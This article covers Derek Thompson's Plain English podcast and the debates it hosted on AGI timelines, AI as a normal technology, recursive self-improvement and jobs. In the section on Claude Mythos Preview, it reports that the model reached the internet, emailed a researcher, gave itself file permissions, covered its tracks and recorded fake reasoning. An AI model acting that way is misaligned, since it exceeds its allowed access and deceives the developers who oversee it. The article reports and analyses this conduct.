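# Derek Thompson's Plain English podcast on AGI timelines and transformative AI

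## The programme and the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology

The Ringer's *Plain English with Derek Thompson* is an American interview podcast with new episodes every Tuesday and Friday. A typical episode is a conversation of about an hour with one guest. Thompson, the host, wrote about technology, culture and politics at The Atlantic for many years. He and the columnist Ezra Klein wrote *Abundance*, which argues for more housing, infrastructure and clean energy. He also publishes essays and edited transcripts of some of his interviews in a newsletter under his own name.

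Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects on the show. Play Podcasts' directory of episodes and their notes, *Plain English with Derek Thompson*, lists 27 entries from 13 February to 15 May 2026. At least six are mainly about AI, and the others cover subjects such as the war in Iran, weight-loss drugs, gambling and American happiness. Thompson is a generalist, and his guests make the specialist claims about AI.

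*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. The notes to The Ringer's *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics* (2025), an interview with the economist Anton Korinek, define it the same way. A *superintelligence* is far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book predicting that such a system would kill everyone, gave the interviewer Yascha Mounk a slightly different definition, a system better than the best human at every mental task. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so a person can expect AGI soon and still doubt that the economy would change quickly. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems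 with little or no human help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that it would begin with a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

Thompson thought AI was important before ChatGPT made it famous. In May 2022 he interviewed the author Steven Johnson for The Ringer's *The Future of AI Is Thrilling, Terrifying, Confusing, and Fascinating*. The episode notes open with the idea that historians in 50 years might regard advances in AI as the most important long-term development of the 2020s, because people were building machines able to mimic human language, creativity and thought. In October 2022 Kevin Roose of The New York Times, the show's first guest, returned for its 100th episode, The Ringer's *Why the Future of AI Should Terrify and Thrill You*, to discuss that year's breakthroughs along with Elon Musk and Twitter.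 Neither set of notes contains a forecast of when AGI might arrive.

### Alternating guests

In the notes to his interview with Clark, which Play Podcasts dates to 27 March 2026, Thompson complained that AI tends to get one-sided coverage. He promised that listeners who heard an intelligent case on one side would hear "a countervailing take" in the next episode. His example was the investor Paul Kedrosky, who had argued on the show ten days earlier that AI was an economic bubble. Thompson must have meant the next episode about AI, since episodes on gambling and taxes came between the Kedrosky and Clark interviews.

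One advantage of the rule is that listeners hear each case at length from someone who believes it. Regular listeners are also unlikely to mistake one guest's confidence for a consensus. Thompson applies the rule to himself too. According to the notes, he invited Kedrosky when his own belief in a bubble was weakening and he wanted to test the change.

Guests interviewed separately do not have to answer each other. Clark appeared ten days after Kedrosky, but in the notes Thompson answers Kedrosky's argument about finance himself, pointing to Anthropic's fast-growing revenue and adding that he does not need Clark to read him a statement about it. The questions he lists for Clark are about danger and responsibility, such as what right a private business has to build for profit something its executives think might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Alternating between guests also gives two cases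 similar time whatever the evidence for each, and it leaves listeners to work out whether the guests disagree about a fact, a forecast or a value.

### Four questions

In *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, a newsletter essay introducing the transcript of his interview with the Atlantic writer Josh Tyrangiel, Thompson (2026) described a debate stuck between people who call AI vaporware and people who think it is a year from automating all white-collar tasks. He worried that East Coast journalists saw him as a mindless booster, while AI builders and investors in San Francisco had yelled at him, somewhat playfully, for writing that AI might be a bubble. He attributed part of the disagreement to a cultural gap between the Bay Area and the rest of the country, and the rest to people treating four separate questions as one.

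The first question is whether AI is useful. Programmers Thompson knew said it had transformed their work, while friends in television news and marketing said it kept disappointing them. He compared it to a light bulb that gives some people a million watts and others darkness. He thought both groups might be right, because its value depends on the job, the model and the prompt.

Whether AI can think is a separate question. By thinking he meant something like the human combination of memory, sense, prediction and taste, as opposed to producing average essays and art. A system that can't think in this sense can still be useful, for example by helping a scientist draft a paper.

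His third question, whether AI is a bubble, is mostly about whether revenue will grow fast enough to repay hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. For much of 2025, Thompson's position was roughly that the tools did valuable work but the companies would not earn the money back in time.

The last question is whether AI is good or bad. Thompson contrasted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who says AI "will save the world", with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that everyone dies if anybody builds a superintelligence. He placed between them people who expect humanity to survive but fear that art, films and relationships will get worse.

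Separating the questions is useful because people often treat evidence on one as if it settled another. A chatbot's invented facts, for instance, reveal little about whether a data centre will pay for itself. The fourth question is less clear-cut than the other three, because Andreessen and Yudkowsky differ in their forecasts as well as their values. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on a forecast that people can build a superintelligence and would lose control of it, and anyone who rejects that forecast has no reason to share his fear. None of the four questions is directly about what kind of technology AI will be.

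Thompson (2026) took that up three months later in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, a newsletter essay of 6 May. He argued that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are fundamentally disagreements over whether AI is "normal".

### The case for a normal technology

The phrase "normal technology" comes from Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, classes AI with electricity and the internet as a *general-purpose technology*, one that people use across most of the economy. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that decides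 its own future. Something on the scale of electricity would still count as transformative AI under the definition above, but they expect the large effects to take decades.

The argument that AI's transformative effects will take decades divides the process into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The first is invention, the development of new methods such as large language models. Benchmarks measure this stage, and it makes headlines. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that even invention is slowed by herding, his term for researchers' tendency to crowd around the same ideas.

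A method then has to become a product, and a capable model may be too unreliable to make a good one. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which an AI system can pass. Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so the score is a poor guide to how much the system would help a law firm.

After that, people have to adopt the product, which means learning where it helps and where it is unsafe. Narayanan cites a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, though it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The 40 percent figure is out of date, since Thompson cited Pew polling in the February interview that put weekly use at 50 to 70 percent. Even so, a technology can reach most people quickly and take up little of their working time.

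Institutional change is the slowest step. Factories got little from electricity until their owners reorganised production around it, and other technologies have been delayed by the need for new laws and norms. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. They write that a stuck institution may never be reformed, whereas individual habits change slowly but predictably.

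Narayanan argues that slow adoption also slows invention. Developers have already used most of what models can learn from the internet, he says, so further progress depends on learning from use in the real world. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

The normal-technology view does not require AI to stop improving. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 not to adopt the view because a model is weak, or to drop it because of a breakthrough. But if news from AI laboratories cannot count against the theory, it has to be tested against other evidence, such as productivity and employment data, which arrive late. Narayanan and Kapoor do predict, more specifically, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

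The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, criticized those predictions. He argued that evolution never selected humans for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think that they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends far more on tools and training than on biology, and that better AI improves what a team of human forecasters can do. Vast amounts of computation help a machine at chess, but they think that forecasting offers no comparable advantage. Forecasting tournaments could settle the disagreement if both sides first agree on how much AI the human team may use.

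The disagreement over recursive self-improvement (RSI) was wider. Alexander treated it as central and wondered why the original essay hardly mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that RSI would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems themselves and cannot be removed by better design. They felt that Alexander had mostly talked past them, and said that the eight to ten moderated conversations they had done in a year worked much better than written rebuttals. This supports hosting opponents together rather than alternating between them as guests.

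### Thompson's question

Thompson explains the view that AI is a normal technology by giving precedents for the things people fear from it. Railways, Standard Oil and AT&T show that new technologies often bring bubbles or monopolies that governments have to deal with. The internal combustion engine destroyed farm jobs and led to long-run growth. Meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous before regulation caught up. Arms races between guns and armour, locks and lockpicks, and viruses and antivirus software reached a balance without destroying the world. These precedents are less reassuring than the word "normal" suggests, since a normal technology can ruin investors and injure workers for years.

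Thompson thought the evidence so far mostly fitted the view that AI is a normal technology. Three and a half years after ChatGPT, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Radiologists' numbers and pay were rising, although their work had seemed easy to automate. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do a single job from 2022 from end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate". Thompson called the essay "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing" he had seen about AI, but then raised the possibility that it was wrong.

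The reply he sets out starts from AI's ability to write code. If AI can improve its own software, each model could build a better one, and capabilities could grow faster than the economy, the law or governments can absorb. Clark puts the chance of reaching that threshold by 2028 at 60 percent. The first country to reach it might gain a lasting advantage in wealth and power. Thompson argues against the historical analogies by pointing out that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

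This reply weakens the evidence from the labour market. People who expect a break at the RSI threshold can accept all of Thompson's figures, because they think the upheaval will come after that threshold. A calm economy in 2026 is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by then, but much weaker evidence about what self-improving systems would do.

Self-improvement by itself does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, though, since they allow for rapid progress in capabilities and attribute the delay to outside obstacles. Their critics have to show either that AI can overcome those obstacles too or that some effects do not depend on overcoming them. Thompson's geopolitical example illustrates the second possibility, since a government can use a much better hacking tool without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments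 overlap little and that a reader can accept one without the other. The slow reorganisation of firms is good evidence for their economic case but much weaker evidence for their safety case, which depends on keeping control of advanced systems.

Neither of them is credited as a guest in the show's notes from February to early April 2026. Thompson and other guests brought the view to *Plain English*. In The Ringer's *America Isn’t Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (2026), the February episode with Tyrangiel, Thompson raised the possibility that AI is a normal technology and pointed out that the telephone took some 70 years to reach half of American households. Six days after his May essay, the economist Alex Imas expressed a related scepticism about mass job losses in The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026).

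### How the view changed during 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor gave RSI more room as the year went on. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and named RSI as a possible cause of one. Ten months earlier, he had written that his argument did not depend on RSI. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he made the case on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein's description of the episode summarises Narayanan's view as being that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies that society has a road map for dealing with it.

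Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the fullest restatement on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL. They now describe two errors. One is believing that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, an assumption they find among AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other is treating existing professions and rules as fixed and making the technology fit them. In their medical example, an optimist expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials but also want to ask how to make drug testing faster.

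The central claim is still the one made in 2025, that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capability will, but the tone is more urgent. The original essay held that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions, whereas the new one begins by saying that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) directly. They argue that most existing tests use tasks whose success is easy to check, where AI has advanced fast, and so miss a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In their own first test, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

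## How near AGI is and how dangerous it might be

Many of the forecasts that put AGI only a few years away come from people at companies trying to build it. Thompson discussed the problem this creates for journalists when Kevin Roose returned to the show in January 2025. In the notes to *Tech Talk* (2025), Thompson reports that members of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories had recently claimed to be less than three years from building AI agents "better than humans at everything". An agent is an AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The deadline implied by the claim, early 2028, has not yet passed.

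Thompson asked Roose how widespread these predictions were, whether people should believe them and what the biggest remaining bottleneck was. He also asked why the news media find it so hard to report responsibly on a technology that doesn't exist yet. The notes include his questions but not Roose's answers.

A reporter can try out a product or interview its users, but can judge a forecast only by the forecaster's reasoning, record and interests. Employees of AI labs are worth listening to because they see new systems first, but their employers also need to attract investors. Checking claims about AI became harder in 2026, when the public could not use some of the most capable systems that existed.

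### Dean Ball on an unprepared government

On 9 March 2026 Thompson interviewed the technology writer Dean Ball about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Thompson (2026) explains in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* that after contract negotiations broke down, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for Chinese companies suspected of spying. Ball had been a White House adviser on AI from April to August 2025 and had helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan, but he called the decision a nearly tyrannical attack on private property. Thompson agreed that it was alarming, because he thought that a state able to destroy a company for refusing a deal could destroy anything it likes.

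According to the notes, Ball concluded from the dispute that AI's capabilities are growing faster than many people want to admit and that the American government is not prepared. The dispute is better evidence for the second claim than for the first, because a government can mishandle a contract with a supplier of any technology, even one that is advancing slowly.

In the edited excerpt, Ball said he thought Biden's officials had pictured something like the Manhattan Project, a race to build one very large model "after which everything is different". He and others in the Trump administration saw the main challenge as diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday work and organisations. Thompson suggested, a little cheekily, that Trump's policy was more globalist than Biden's, since it exempted tens of billions of dollars of computer parts from tariffs and promoted chip sales abroad, including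 to China. Ball largely agreed, though he preferred to talk about "global ecosystems" built around American chips.

Although Ball emphasises diffusion, he told another interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years. This forecast is much looser than the laboratories' three years, and it leaves room for a long period in which the main difficulty is getting organisations to use the AI that already exists. Ball later joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

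### Jack Clark and the nuclear comparison

Clark's interview followed on 27 March. Thompson presents it in the episode notes as part of his effort to balance opposing views (Thompson, 2026, *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It's Building It Anyway*). The edited transcript, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026), opens with a hard question for the company. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared allowing exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asked why American law, which does not let private companies build nuclear weapons, should let them build AI for profit.

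Clark replied that AI is like a factory that turns out cars, micro scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once. Society therefore has to decide how to govern the factory and what people may do with its products. Earlier technologies were simpler, he said, because particular industries built them for particular purposes.

Thompson didn't think this answered the question. He asked for "a robust defense of why this is the private sector's job". He observed that people use the nuclear analogy to argue for export controls, international cooperation and government attention, and asked why it should stop applying when it counts against private control.

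Clark then described Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The two had tested how well AI models understood nuclear technology and used the results to develop safeguards. He thought a company should identify the areas where its technology is too dangerous to deploy and work with government to remove those abilities. He said most of the industry was also doing this for biological weapons.

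In Thompson's summary, the nuclear comparison holds for the parts of AI that resemble nuclear weapons, but not for the parts that make office workers a little more productive. Clark added that some products fall in between, such as a system that greatly accelerated biology, which might be too dangerous for general release but very valuable to some users. Companies would have to work out with government and academia who should get it.

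Clark's answer is a good argument against banning AI altogether, since a ban would also stop the harmless uses, but it is a weaker answer to Thompson's question. Thompson asked why a private company should own the factory, and Clark explained which products the company should hold back. A government could, for instance, take charge of the most advanced development and leave ordinary applications to business. Clark gave no reason for preferring the present arrangement.

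Thompson also found it strange for a company to announce that its success might put tens of millions of people out of work and carry "a non-zero chance" of ending the human race. He said Henry Ford could truthfully have warned that cars would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans every decade, but didn't. Clark answered that the technology industry had lost an enormous amount of trust by promising only benefits, particularly from social media. Anthropic was setting up the Anthropic Institute to share more of what it expected to happen. Clark's answer is a reasonable defence of candour, but a company that warns people about a risk still has to justify imposing it on them.

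### Clark's forecast of self-improving AI

The 60 percent forecast that Thompson quoted in his May essay comes from *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), an issue of Clark's newsletter published five weeks after the interview. Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more, meaning that a leading AI model could train its own successor without human help. He puts the chance for 2027 at 30 percent and does not expect it in 2026, although he thinks someone might demonstrate it with a smaller model within a year or two. Thompson shortened the deadline to "by 2028", which readers could take to mean a year earlier than Clark intended.

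Clark's forecast is narrower than a forecast of AGI. A model might be able to train a successor and still be bad at many other kinds of work, and the successor might be only slightly better. Clark expects that relatively uncreative systems could improve themselves, but more slowly than systems with original ideas.

He bases his argument on many tests of the skills AI research requires. He acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them.

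| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Solve real software problems | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Speed up code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

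A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code in the last task four times faster. Clark also uses estimates from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Much of a researcher's day consists of shorter jobs, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. But a 50 percent success rate is more useful to an engineer who checks the results than to a system working through a long series of tasks alone.

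PostTrainBench is the test most like the event Clark is forecasting, in which an AI system builds its successor. It measures how well AI systems can further train small language models to raise those models' scores. In April 2026 the best systems scored 25 to 28 percent, about half the 51 percent scored by versions that researchers at leading laboratories had trained.

Clark concludes that AI can automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he is unsure about research. He thinks the field mostly advances when people make a working system larger, find what breaks and fix it, but that it occasionally needs a new idea, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Thompson had planned to ask Clark in March why AI still seemed so inept at original insights, and Clark gives this weakness as his reason for not expecting full automation in 2027.

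The evidence on originality has improved since then. In May, one of Clark's examples was a trial in which mathematicians had a Gemini model attempt about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians found one of them interesting. In November, Clark reported in *Import AI 480* that a startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum computers and had been open since 2008. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, as Clark said in May. Software can check every step of a proof, whereas a new idea for training AI may require expensive experiments whose results are hard to interpret.

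Clark now says the world is in the early stages of the "singularity", which he defines as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. That could happen while humans still direct AI research, so he is not claiming that his May forecast has come true.

The danger he describes comes partly from alignment errors that compound as each generation of AI passes them on to the next. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. If an alignment method is 99.9 percent accurate, the accuracy would fall to about 95 percent after 50 generations and about 61 percent after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, so it matters whether humans remain involved.

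Clark repeated the forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) and said that progress would, if anything, accelerate. In June he and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote about AI's effect on Anthropic's own work. As Fortune (2026) reported, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean research is moving eight times as fast. Fortune also reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development while preparing to sell shares to the public. If a pause bound every company, they would at least lose the excuse that stopping alone would only help competitors.

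Clark expects the economy to change more slowly than AI itself. In September he told NPR that AI would keep improving very fast but would spread "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). His view of how fast AI will spread is therefore fairly close to that of the people who call AI a normal technology.

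### The model that Anthropic withheld

Less than two weeks after Clark's interview, Anthropic had to apply his idea of holding back dangerous products. In early April it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. Roose discussed the decision on the show on 21 April, and Thompson (2026) published an excerpt in *The Most Powerful and Dangerous AI Model Yet*.

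Roose said that Anthropic had given about 40 technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. They could use the model only to find and repair security flaws in important software. Anthropic said that Mythos had discovered previously unknown flaws, or *zero-days*, in every major operating system and web browser, including some flaws that were more than 20 years old.

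When Thompson asked what the company was so afraid of, Roose said attackers with such a model could break into the software that banks, hospitals and governments rely on. Limiting access gave defenders time to fix the flaws before attackers found them.

Thompson had also read from a JPMorgan analysis that described rare but stranger behaviour. Mythos had found a way onto the internet and emailed a researcher who was eating a sandwich in a park. In another case it gave itself permission to edit a file and then covered its tracks, and in some tasks it recorded fake reasoning. These examples raise a different worry from the one Roose described, because withholding a model keeps it away from criminals but does not protect a company if the model deceives its own developers.

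In the notes, Thompson considers whether Anthropic was marketing its own power by withholding Mythos. He answers that Mythos made the largest single leap in three years on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 evaluations. That is good evidence that the model was unusually capable, but it does not settle why Anthropic withheld it, since the company could have been both worried about safety and pleased with the publicity.

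The case also shows a problem with Clark's factory. He had proposed removing dangerous abilities from AI products, but Roose pointed out that the skills that make a model good at writing software also make it good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic could not easily sell one without the other, so it restricted who could use the model. The notes list "the road to AGI" among the topics of the conversation but do not include a date from either man.

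Two weeks after the Mythos episode, Thompson concluded in an essay on normal technology that AI was "abnormal" in its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. By their account, Thompson accepted their view of the economy but thought that AI's new abilities could surprise even its developers, and that this might justify governments stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

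Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers don't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay economic effects, but they argue that restrictions won't work for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by paying experts to find flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power companies defend themselves.

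The reasoning behind Project Glasswing suggests that a delay of a few months can still be valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They disagree with Thompson less about whether delay helps than about how far governments should go to obtain it. They complain, with some justification, that he left the restrictions vague. But their reply is about people misusing AI and has little bearing on a model that hides what it is doing.

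### Rival laboratories and biological weapons

A company that holds back a model also has to consider its competitors. Roose returned on 6 October 2026 for *The Bitter Rivalries Behind the Race to Build Superintelligence*, an episode about his book *The AGI Chronicles* and the rivalries between Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Thompson writes in the episode notes that the three men have very different ideas about what the technology should become, and that their rivalries helped drive the industry to this point. If so, the founders' personal fears about AI may offer limited protection, because each has a reason to keep up with the others.

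Three days later Thompson spoke to Ashish Jha, a physician who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19. They spoke because the death of a researcher at a plague institute in Siberia had led to rumours of biological warfare, and they also discussed how AI could make biological weapons more accessible. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI may make the necessary information easier to get, but point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can make those steps harder by screening orders for synthetic biological material. How much AI adds to the danger therefore depends on whether lack of knowledge now stops most potential attackers.

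The philosopher Will MacAskill appeared on 27 October to discuss effective altruism, the movement he helped found to work out how to do the most good. In his notes, Thompson connects the movement to the technologies people choose to build, but he doesn't give MacAskill's view of the risk from AI.

### Is recursive self-improvement coming in 2027?

For Thanksgiving 2026, Thompson and Timothy Lee, who edits the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote *How to Sound Like an Expert in the 5 Biggest AI Debates* (2026), a guide that presents both sides of each debate. One of the questions is whether an explosion of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is coming in 2027. They say it could be the most important achievement in the history of technology, and potentially the most dangerous.

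The first argument for yes is that outsiders do not know what the best models can do, because laboratories are using them privately to build new AI systems and to solve famous mathematical problems. This is the reporting problem of January 2025 again, except that the technology now exists in private. Secrecy is a reason not to rule out rapid progress, but it is not evidence of it. Many experts at those laboratories believe that RSI is close, and their opinions count for more, although even Clark thought in May that full automation in 2027 was less likely than not.

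AI's weakness in original research, which made Clark cautious, can also support the case for no. In May he wrote that no AI system had produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since Move 37, a famously inventive move by the Go-playing system AlphaGo. He counted this as weak evidence against his own forecast. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof, which came later, weakens the point, at least for mathematics. Clark also described an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction to explore in AI safety. The agents devised methods that beat the company's own baseline, but the experiment was small and the methods did not yet carry over to a production model.

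The other side has stronger support, because AI can complete increasingly long tasks. Clark cites Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thought it reasonable to expect systems to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026, roughly eight times the figure Clark gave for earlier in the year. A startup called Recursive Superintelligence had also raised $500 million from investors to pursue automated research.

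Both sides could be partly right. A system that works alone for 100 hours can take over a lot of engineering without being able to choose a promising direction for research. AI could be making human researchers much faster but still be unable to replace them. That would fall short of automated research as Clark defines it, but it might bring automated research closer, since the same researchers are trying to build models that can work without them.

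The shortage of original ideas is a reason to doubt a 2027 date, though not a strong one if Clark is right that most progress depends on engineering rather than invention. The fake reasoning that Mythos recorded is worrying because, if no human checks the work, a model that misreports what it did could mislead the next model in the chain.

Thompson gives no date or probability of his own for AGI or RSI in the episode notes, the published excerpts or the free portions of his essays. He comes closest in May, when he compares Clark's 60 percent with the odds prediction markets gave the Democrats of winning the next presidential election.

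## Whether AI will replace workers

Thompson has taken a firmer position on jobs than on when AGI will arrive. In May 2026 he told the economist Alex Imas that he thought the prediction of an AI "jobs apocalypse" was implausible. Six months earlier he had asked Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, what would happen to the economy if AI could do nearly everyone's job. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts experts by how soon they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably and how strongly they expect the economy to create new jobs. It places Korinek, Amodei and Altman among "the alarmed" and Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient".

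### Korinek on an economy with AGI

The Korinek episode of 18 November 2025 followed several shows about a possible AI bubble. Thompson began from the opposite premise, "What if AI goes right?", without endorsing it. In the excerpt The Ringer published, he pointed out that the executives forecasting AGI were businessmen who needed to persuade investors that something enormous was coming, and he asked Korinek why anyone should believe them.

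Korinek called AGI by the end of the decade a bet, and gave three reasons for taking it seriously. AI systems have improved predictably as developers gave them more computing power. He also writes regular reports on how scientists can use AI, and the progress between reports has repeatedly astonished him. Finally, the human brain is a neural network with general intelligence, so such a network is possible. This last reason is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, since birds showed that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The predictable improvement with computing power is better evidence, though Korinek acknowledged that such trends sometimes stop.

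The episode notes list "quiet AGI versus loud AGI" as a topic but do not define the terms. They plausibly mean that a quiet AGI would exist for some time with little visible effect on jobs or growth, while a loud one would disrupt both immediately. If so, quiet AGI is compatible with much of the normal-technology view, in which capability arrives long before its economic effects.

Korinek and Thompson also discussed Baumol's cost disease, which explains why services become more expensive when their productivity hardly grows. A string quartet needs as many musicians to play Beethoven as it did in 1800, but musicians' pay has risen because they would otherwise have left for industries where each worker produces far more. Concerts therefore cost more relative to manufactured goods. If AI made legal advice and software nearly free, spending would similarly shift towards work that still needed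 people, such as nursing or plumbing. Those occupations might employ more people, but they would also limit how fast the economy could grow. Capable robots, another topic in the notes, could remove much of the protection these jobs have from automation.

The notes use the phrase "AGI Great Depression" for the outcome that policy should prevent. In a Fortune profile of Imas, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a scenario in which automation eliminates most jobs and wages collapse as a share of income. The money goes to owners of capital, who already have most of what they want, so although machines can produce more of everything, businesses can't sell it all. Imas takes the scenario very seriously, although he is optimistic about human jobs.

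The notes do not list the policies that Korinek and Thompson discussed. To prevent such a depression, a government would have to get income to people who no longer earned wages, for example through cash payments or shares in AI companies. Retraining would help less, because AGI could do most of the new jobs too.

### Thompson's three scenarios

In his interview with Josh Tyrangiel on 13 February 2026, Thompson said that AI might displace few workers, bring large changes slowly, or bring them very fast. His example of little displacement, in the transcript he published, is Excel. He said journalists might once have predicted that nobody would work with spreadsheets after software automated them, but now everybody does. Tyrangiel added the example of software that listens to medical appointments and writes up the notes. It saves younger doctors an hour or two a day, which could keep more of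 them in the profession, and the records could create work for data analysts.

Thompson's main example of slow change was the telephone, which took 70 years to reach half of American households, from Alexander Graham Bell's patent in 1876 to the 1940s. Tyrangiel said that electricity took four or five decades to become fairly widespread. Many factory owners had built their factories on top of a steam engine in the basement, so they waited for their equipment to become obsolete before switching. The government also had to subsidise connections, particularly in rural areas.

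These precedents are better evidence that workers will lose their jobs slowly than that they will keep them. AI also reaches people through phones and computers they already own, so they don't have to replace equipment the way factories replaced steam engines. About 25 percent of American workplaces used AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Employers have therefore adopted AI more slowly than individuals, based on the Pew polling Thompson cited on weekly personal use, but much faster than people adopted the telephone.

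Tyrangiel gave two reasons why this time might be different. The first was that AI can help install itself. People had to build a grid and wire the factories for electricity, whereas a manager can ask a tool such as Claude Code to connect an AI system to a company's data and fix any problems. He thought some customer service jobs might disappear within the year.

His other reason was pressure from investors. Large companies had spent billions of dollars on AI, and Wall Street wanted financial results immediately. Chief executives told Tyrangiel that they liked their workforces and would rather take their time, but the fastest way to show results was to cut jobs, even if the automation was not yet good enough. This pressure worried him more than the speed of the technology.

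If AI installs itself, companies should be able to maintain their output with fewer people. If investors are forcing companies to cut jobs too early, service should get worse and some companies should end up rehiring. A company could announce that AI has replaced 1,000 workers in either case, so the announcement is weak evidence of what AI can do.

Managers may also resist the pressure. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the political writer Richard Hanania, who listed eight reasons for a middle manager to keep employees whose reports AI could write. They include having people to boss around and someone to share the blame. The low layoff rate of 2026 fits Hanania's account better than Tyrangiel's, at least while the economy is growing.

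Thompson said in February that the strongest argument that AI would displace few workers, or displace them slowly, was one word, "History". Unemployment was below 5 percent, and he wrote in his introduction to the transcript that it was hard to see any effect of AI on the labour market. He still treated fast displacement as a serious possibility. In his 6 May essay on normal technology, he again found the evidence so far reassuring and asked whether it would last.

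### Why automation can leave people with work

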